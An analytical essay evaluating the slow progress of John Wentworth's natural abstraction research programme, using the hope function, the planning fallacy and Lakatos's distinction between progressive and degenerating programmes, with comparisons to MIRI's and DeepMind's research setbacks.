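Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade both tried to compute the abstractions in the Game of Life, and Wentworth reported only that this "basically did not work". People easily recognise patterns in the Game of Life, such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Since these abstractions exist, a method that can't find anything like a glider is probably flawed.

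His attempts on neural networks used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For a digit classifier, he computed which small changes to the training images would push the trained weights in the directions where the loss rises most steeply. He hoped this would help translate features between networks, but a handful of images that the network got wrong or only just got right dominated the result.

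A digit generator gave better results. Such a network turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image, G(z). Wentworth computed the matrix of derivatives

J = ∂G/∂z

which gives the change in every pixel for a small change in each number. A singular value decomposition of J finds the directions in z that change the image most, along with the change each produces. He found two things:

- When two separately trained generators produced nearly the same image, they roughly agreed on which small changes to it were easy to make.
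- Patches of the image that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few directions in z. Apart from those directions, the patches varied roughly independently.

The second finding, a local version of the mediation condition for natural latents, is the clearest empirical success in the record, though a small one. Wentworth described it as rough heuristic testing, not a test of predictions carefully derived from the theory. The generators had learned from the same data, which makes them more likely to agree, and he describes no comparison with untrained generators. Related results have changed considerably when researchers added that control.

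### The image editor

By late 2023 the theory could handle approximation, and Wentworth and Lorell turned to building a product. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue with someone evaluating his grant application, Wentworth says he had spent years writing up his results, but "close to zero" people had usefully built on the technical work. He hoped to learn more from a product than from other people's comments. The product didn't have to be polished, because if the theory was right, even a crude tool should do things no other tool could.

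Wentworth and Lorell planned to take a standard image generator, find the natural latents inside it and let users edit them. If the latents matched human concepts, a user could turn one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They chose the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn something from the failure. After three to four months the editor didn't work well, and they had learned very little.

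Wentworth later said that the editor had worked about as well as the digit generator, but that he had raised his standard. He had been content to move anything in the digits in any natural way, whereas with the editor he wanted to move one person's head. So the success of 2022 and the failure of 2024 are roughly the same result, and the table makes the programme look more erratic than it was. This also means that two years of theory hadn't visibly improved the practical results.

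The failure was such weak evidence against the theory because the builders took shortcuts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being right, and thinks a crude editor would work 10% of the time if the theory is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong. When the editor fails, their belief in the theory falls only to 48%. If a careful version would work 80% of the time under a correct theory, and still 2% under a wrong one, its failure would cut their belief to 17%. A quick attempt is worthwhile when it is likely to succeed or when the builders can see which part broke, and the editor met neither condition.

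### Was the gap harder to cross than expected?

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that theory had progressed considerably faster than expected and that putting it into practice had gone slightly slower. He called this combination a potential "red flag", because a theory that was losing touch with reality would look the same to the people developing it. He thought the difference was still too small to worry about.

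At the end of 2024, a reader quoted this remark to him and asked how hard it had been to close the gap between theory and practice. Wentworth answered that it had been about as hard as he expected. He also thought that he and Lorell had achieved far more than he would have predicted in 2020 for two people, especially without regular feedback from experiments.

Wentworth had made two sets of forecasts, one longer than the other. *The Plan* said that most of the work of understanding abstraction would go into crossing the gap between theory and practice, and that this would be very hard only the first few times. Privately, he estimated that the whole plan would take eight years, with about three for the core theory and five for putting it into practice. That gave him until about the end of 2029, so he wasn't behind schedule when he had no working application in 2024. But he had also forecast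 algorithms in the first half of 2022, which made him more than two years late. Outsiders should give more weight to the short forecasts, because their dates have already passed.

### How much should a long wait change one's mind?

Psychologists have studied this problem as the "hope function", a name Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold gave it in a 1994 paper on fruitless searches. In one of their examples, there is an 80% probability that a letter is in a desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After someone has searched four drawers without finding it, the probability that it is in the desk falls to two thirds, and after seven drawers to one third. But the probability that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four drawers and 33% after seven.

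A research programme differs from a desk because nobody knows how many drawers there are. Suppose that in April 2021 someone gave a 70% chance that the major tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis would happen eventually. Suppose they also thought that, if the tests were coming, the wait was as likely to be shorter than two years as longer. The numbers are illustrative, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. Let S(t) be the probability of still waiting after t years if the tests are coming. Then after t years without them, the probability that they will ever come is

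0.7 · S(t) / (0.7 · S(t) + 0.3)

The result depends on the shape of S(t), and two shapes are worth comparing.

In the simpler one, the chance per year stays constant, so S(t) halves every two years and is 1/8 after six. The probability that the tests will come then falls to 0.0875/0.3875, or about 23%. If they do come, the median remaining wait is still two years, however long one has waited.

A constant chance makes sense only if one knows how hard the problem is. If the difficulty is unknown, a long wait is also evidence that the problem is hard. To model this, let the yearly rate λ be unknown, with an average of one half and the density 2e^(−2λ). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

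S(t) = ∫ 2e^(−2λ) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + t/2)

The median wait is again two years at the start. After six years S is 1/4, and the probability that the tests will come is 0.175/0.475, or about 37%. But by then the expected rate has fallen from one half to one eighth, and the median remaining wait is eight years.

| Years waited | Tests will come (constant chance) | Tests will come (unknown difficulty) | Median remaining wait (constant chance) | Median remaining wait (unknown difficulty) |
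|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 | 37% | 44% | 2 years | 6 years |
| 6 | 23% | 37% | 2 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 7% | 28% | 2 years | 12 years |

The wait will reach six years in April 2027. If no major test has appeared by then, someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is should think it more likely that the tests will come eventually than someone who assumes a constant chance, but less likely that they will come soon. The probability of a test within the following two years is about 7% with unknown difficulty and 11% with a constant chance, down from 35% for both at the start. The choice of model therefore makes little difference to a funder or researcher who needs the results within a few years.

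The starting figures matter at least as much as the shape. If the median wait at the outset was four years instead of two, the 23% becomes 45%. The same correction applies if the researchers spent only half the time working towards the tests, because years without a search give no evidence about what a search would find. This is relevant here because few people work on the agenda. An online review of AI safety research, in its entry on *Natural abstractions*, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time workers, including people such as Eisenstat who mainly develop theories of their own.

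### Late projects that finish and late projects that don't

Almost everyone expects projects to finish sooner than they do. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. People imagine the steps of a project and add up the time, but pay too little attention to how long similar projects took. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. When asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it could, they answered 49 days on average, still less than the actual time.

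If nearly all projects run late, a delay is weak evidence about whether a project will succeed. But many similar projects may never have been finished, as Kahneman learned while working with a team in Israel on a school textbook. The team members estimated that they would finish in about two years, but the book took eight. A few minutes after they made the estimate, Kahneman asked an expert on the team how similar groups had done. The expert, who had made the same optimistic estimate as everyone else, recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

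Wentworth knew about the planning fallacy and meant his public estimate, a better than even chance that the plan would work in time, to allow for it. *The Plan* also compares his work with the slow progress of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on the foundations of agency. He argued that MIRI had asked the wrong questions. It wanted to design an AI with certain properties, while he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets, and could therefore learn from many existing examples.

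He may have been right about MIRI, but people usually commit the planning fallacy by setting aside a discouraging comparison because they think their case is different. He also seems to have allowed for surprises only in his long-range estimate. His forecast of algorithms by mid-2022, which he said he expected or hoped for, left no room for a failed approach, although one had failed a few months earlier.

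### Progressive and degenerating programmes

In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos wrote about a related problem, how scientists respond when a prediction fails. He argued that they keep the theory's core claims and change the surrounding assumptions, and that they are often right to do so. He called a research programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away past failures.

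In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit, and they were right only once. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they looked for a planet pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune within about one degree of the position that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. Mercury strayed too, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

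Le Verrier used the same reasoning to predict Neptune and Vulcan, and when he proposed Vulcan nobody could have known that it would fail. This is a serious weakness in Lakatos's distinction as a guide to decisions. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the rule never requires anyone to stop. Lakatos more or less accepted this. He thought people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing and kept the record public.

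The core claim of Wentworth's programme is that the world has summaries that many kinds of mind will use. The definition of a summary has changed twice, most recently to natural latents. That latest change fixed the trouble with approximation and led to the theorem about translating between two minds, which Lakatos would call theoretical progress. He also required observations to confirm some of the new predictions, and the programme has little evidence of this kind. Its best experimental result, the digit generator, came before natural latents. So the programme isn't clearly degenerating, but there isn't enough evidence to call it progressive.

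### Signs that can be checked

Feyerabend's objection can't be fully answered, but the psychology and the philosophy together suggest six things an outsider can look for before the question is settled.

1. **Dated forecasts.** Nobody can tell whether a programme is late if it never said when anything would happen.
2. **Reasons given in advance.** An obstacle that researchers predicted is less worrying than one they discovered afterwards, since almost any failure can be explained once it has happened.
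3. **Intermediate results.** These should include some that could have gone wrong for reasons outside the theory, because theorems alone can accumulate even if the theory describes nothing.
4. **Failures that teach something.** A useful failure rules out an approach or identifies the faulty part.
5. **Use by outsiders.** People with no stake in a programme have little reason to build on it unless it helps them.
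6. **A stated stopping point.** Deciding in advance which result would end the work makes it harder to keep extending the deadline.

We can check whether these signs are fair by applying them to different kinds of programmes. MIRI and Google DeepMind each announced that a line of their research had disappointed them. MIRI's was as theoretical as Wentworth's, while Google DeepMind's was thoroughly empirical.

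In 2017 MIRI started work on new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than networks trained by gradient descent. It decided to keep most of the results private. In December 2020, MIRI announced in a strategy update that progress had been limited. Nate Soares wrote in the update that the project had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because progress was too slow if advanced AI was going to arrive soon.

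In March 2025, the DeepMind interpretability team behind Gemma Scope reported testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages to a chatbot. If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model really uses, a detector that reads a few of them should work well on unfamiliar prompts. The team compared such detectors with a linear classifier trained on the raw activations. The linear classifier was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt, and the SAE detectors did worse. The SAEs might have been trained on the wrong kind of text, so the team trained some on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still considered them useful for exploring data.

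| Sign | Natural abstractions | MIRI, 2017–2020 | DeepMind's work on SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | Several in 2021, mostly missed; none in 2025 | None in public | None in public |
| Reasons given in advance | The gap between theory and practice, yes; the trouble with chaos, only in part | Three possible causes, named afterwards | An excuse raised afterwards, then tested |
| Intermediate results | Many theorems, one small experiment that worked | Mostly private | Public tools and experiments |
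| Failures that teach | Linear approximation, yes; the image editor, hardly | Little that outsiders can use | Yes, because a simpler method did better on the same task |
| Use by outsiders | A few theorists | Hardly possible | Wide use, including by Lan and colleagues |
| Stopping point | A review after six months in 2021; yearly reports since, but no result that would end the work | None in public, but MIRI did stop | None in public, but the team changed course after the test |

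DeepMind does best on these signs, but its problem was also much easier to test because the team already had a working tool, a rival method and a task with right answers. An experiment could therefore give an answer quickly. Wentworth was still trying to build the tool. It would be fairer to compare his programme with the work on sparse autoencoders before anyone had a usable one, but nobody kept a yearly record of that work.

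Judging researchers by the number of deadlines they miss would reward those who keep quiet. MIRI, for example, missed no public deadlines because it had set none. Wentworth's late-2022 update went further than most by attaching a probability to one forecast, a 40% chance that within a year or two the alignment field would mainly be decoding the internal language of neural networks. Publishing such forecasts is a point in his favour even where they failed. The 2025 update lists the open problems in some detail but doesn't predict when any of them will be solved, which is a bad sign. It also doesn't report on the second image-generator project that was under way a year earlier.

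The evidence about outside use is more mixed than "close to zero" suggests. In the dialogue with the grant evaluator, Wentworth added that fewer than half a dozen people had usefully identified technical problems in his work. The evaluator thought six would be a decent number, and doubted that the early development of relativity or quantum mechanics had needed many more. Wentworth also had a reason not to seek a wide audience, because he worried that the results would be dangerous to share exactly when they were most useful. Since then, other people have commented on natural latents, checked proofs and developed related theories, and one reader said that a version based on the lengths of computer programs had made the idea look more useful for the theory of agents. But these people already worked on such theories. It would be much better evidence if someone who doesn't care about natural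 latents used them to edit images or simulate fluids.

Readers of the 2025 update disagreed about how much the programme has achieved. At the end of 2024, Wentworth had estimated that he and Lorell would feel roughly on track if they became three to four times as productive, and he thought that working with Lorell had already tripled his own output. A year later, one reader replied that the progress didn't look fast enough to justify this. Another guessed that at least 10,000 existing contributions had done as much as the programme for our understanding of concepts, and later said it might be closer to 1,000. The first reader, though critical of the mathematics, strongly disagreed with that figure and ranked Wentworth among the best philosophers of alignment. With so little experimental feedback, people who know the work well can disagree this much and have no way to settle it.

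On balance, the signs justify rating the programme's chances lower than in 2021 and having considerable doubt about any new short deadline, but they don't justify treating the programme as finished. Wentworth could still turn the 2022 red flag into a proper stopping point by saying how large the gap between theory and practice would have to grow, or which simple system the algorithms must handle by which year.

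### Doubting the programme and doubting the hypothesis

The delays are only weak evidence about whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. A delay counts against the hypothesis only if it was less likely to happen if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and most of the known causes would have operated either way. Linear approximations fail in chaotic systems, and conferences take up the same amount of time, whether or not minds share concepts. Suppose, again for illustration, that the hypothesis starts at 50%, and that the chance of seeing no major test after six years is 70% if it is true and 80% if it is false. The wait then lowers the hypothesis only to about 47%, whereas the same wait cut the probability of the tests happening from 70% to 37% or less.

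A fluid simulator based on natural latents would be a major success for the programme, and could replace the summaries that engineers now choose by hand when they simulate a flow at several scales. But it would show only that fluids have good summaries, not that neural networks or people learn to use them. The image editor was more relevant to the question of shared concepts, because its success would have linked latents inside a network to things that users recognise.

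Wentworth and Lorell rely on other people's experiments when they argue that minds converge. Their 2025 paper cites the apparently human concepts inside neural networks, the success of grafting parts of one network onto another, and the work of Huh and colleagues. They overstate this evidence when they call it ample. The stitched colour classifier showed that a successful graft doesn't prove that two networks share concepts, and the similarities that Huh and colleagues found turned out to be loose. Still, these experiments bear directly on the hypothesis, regardless of Wentworth's project.

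The objections to the hypothesis don't depend on the delays either, though a working abstraction thermometer could help to test them. The forum essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* makes the same objection to this hypothesis as to the Platonic one. When Wentworth announced the project in 2021, one reader accepted that compact summaries are useful but not that there is only one natural set of them. The reader pointed out that cultures and schools of science divide the same subject in different ways, even though all their members have human brains. In 2025, another reader thought that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the design of the human mind.

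The delay matters most for claims that nobody else is testing. Existing comparisons of networks already provide evidence about how widely neurons and features recur. But the planned experiments were the main expected source of evidence on the claims that most physical systems have short summaries and that those summaries come in discrete units. Until someone runs them, there is little reason to be more confident of either claim than in 2021.
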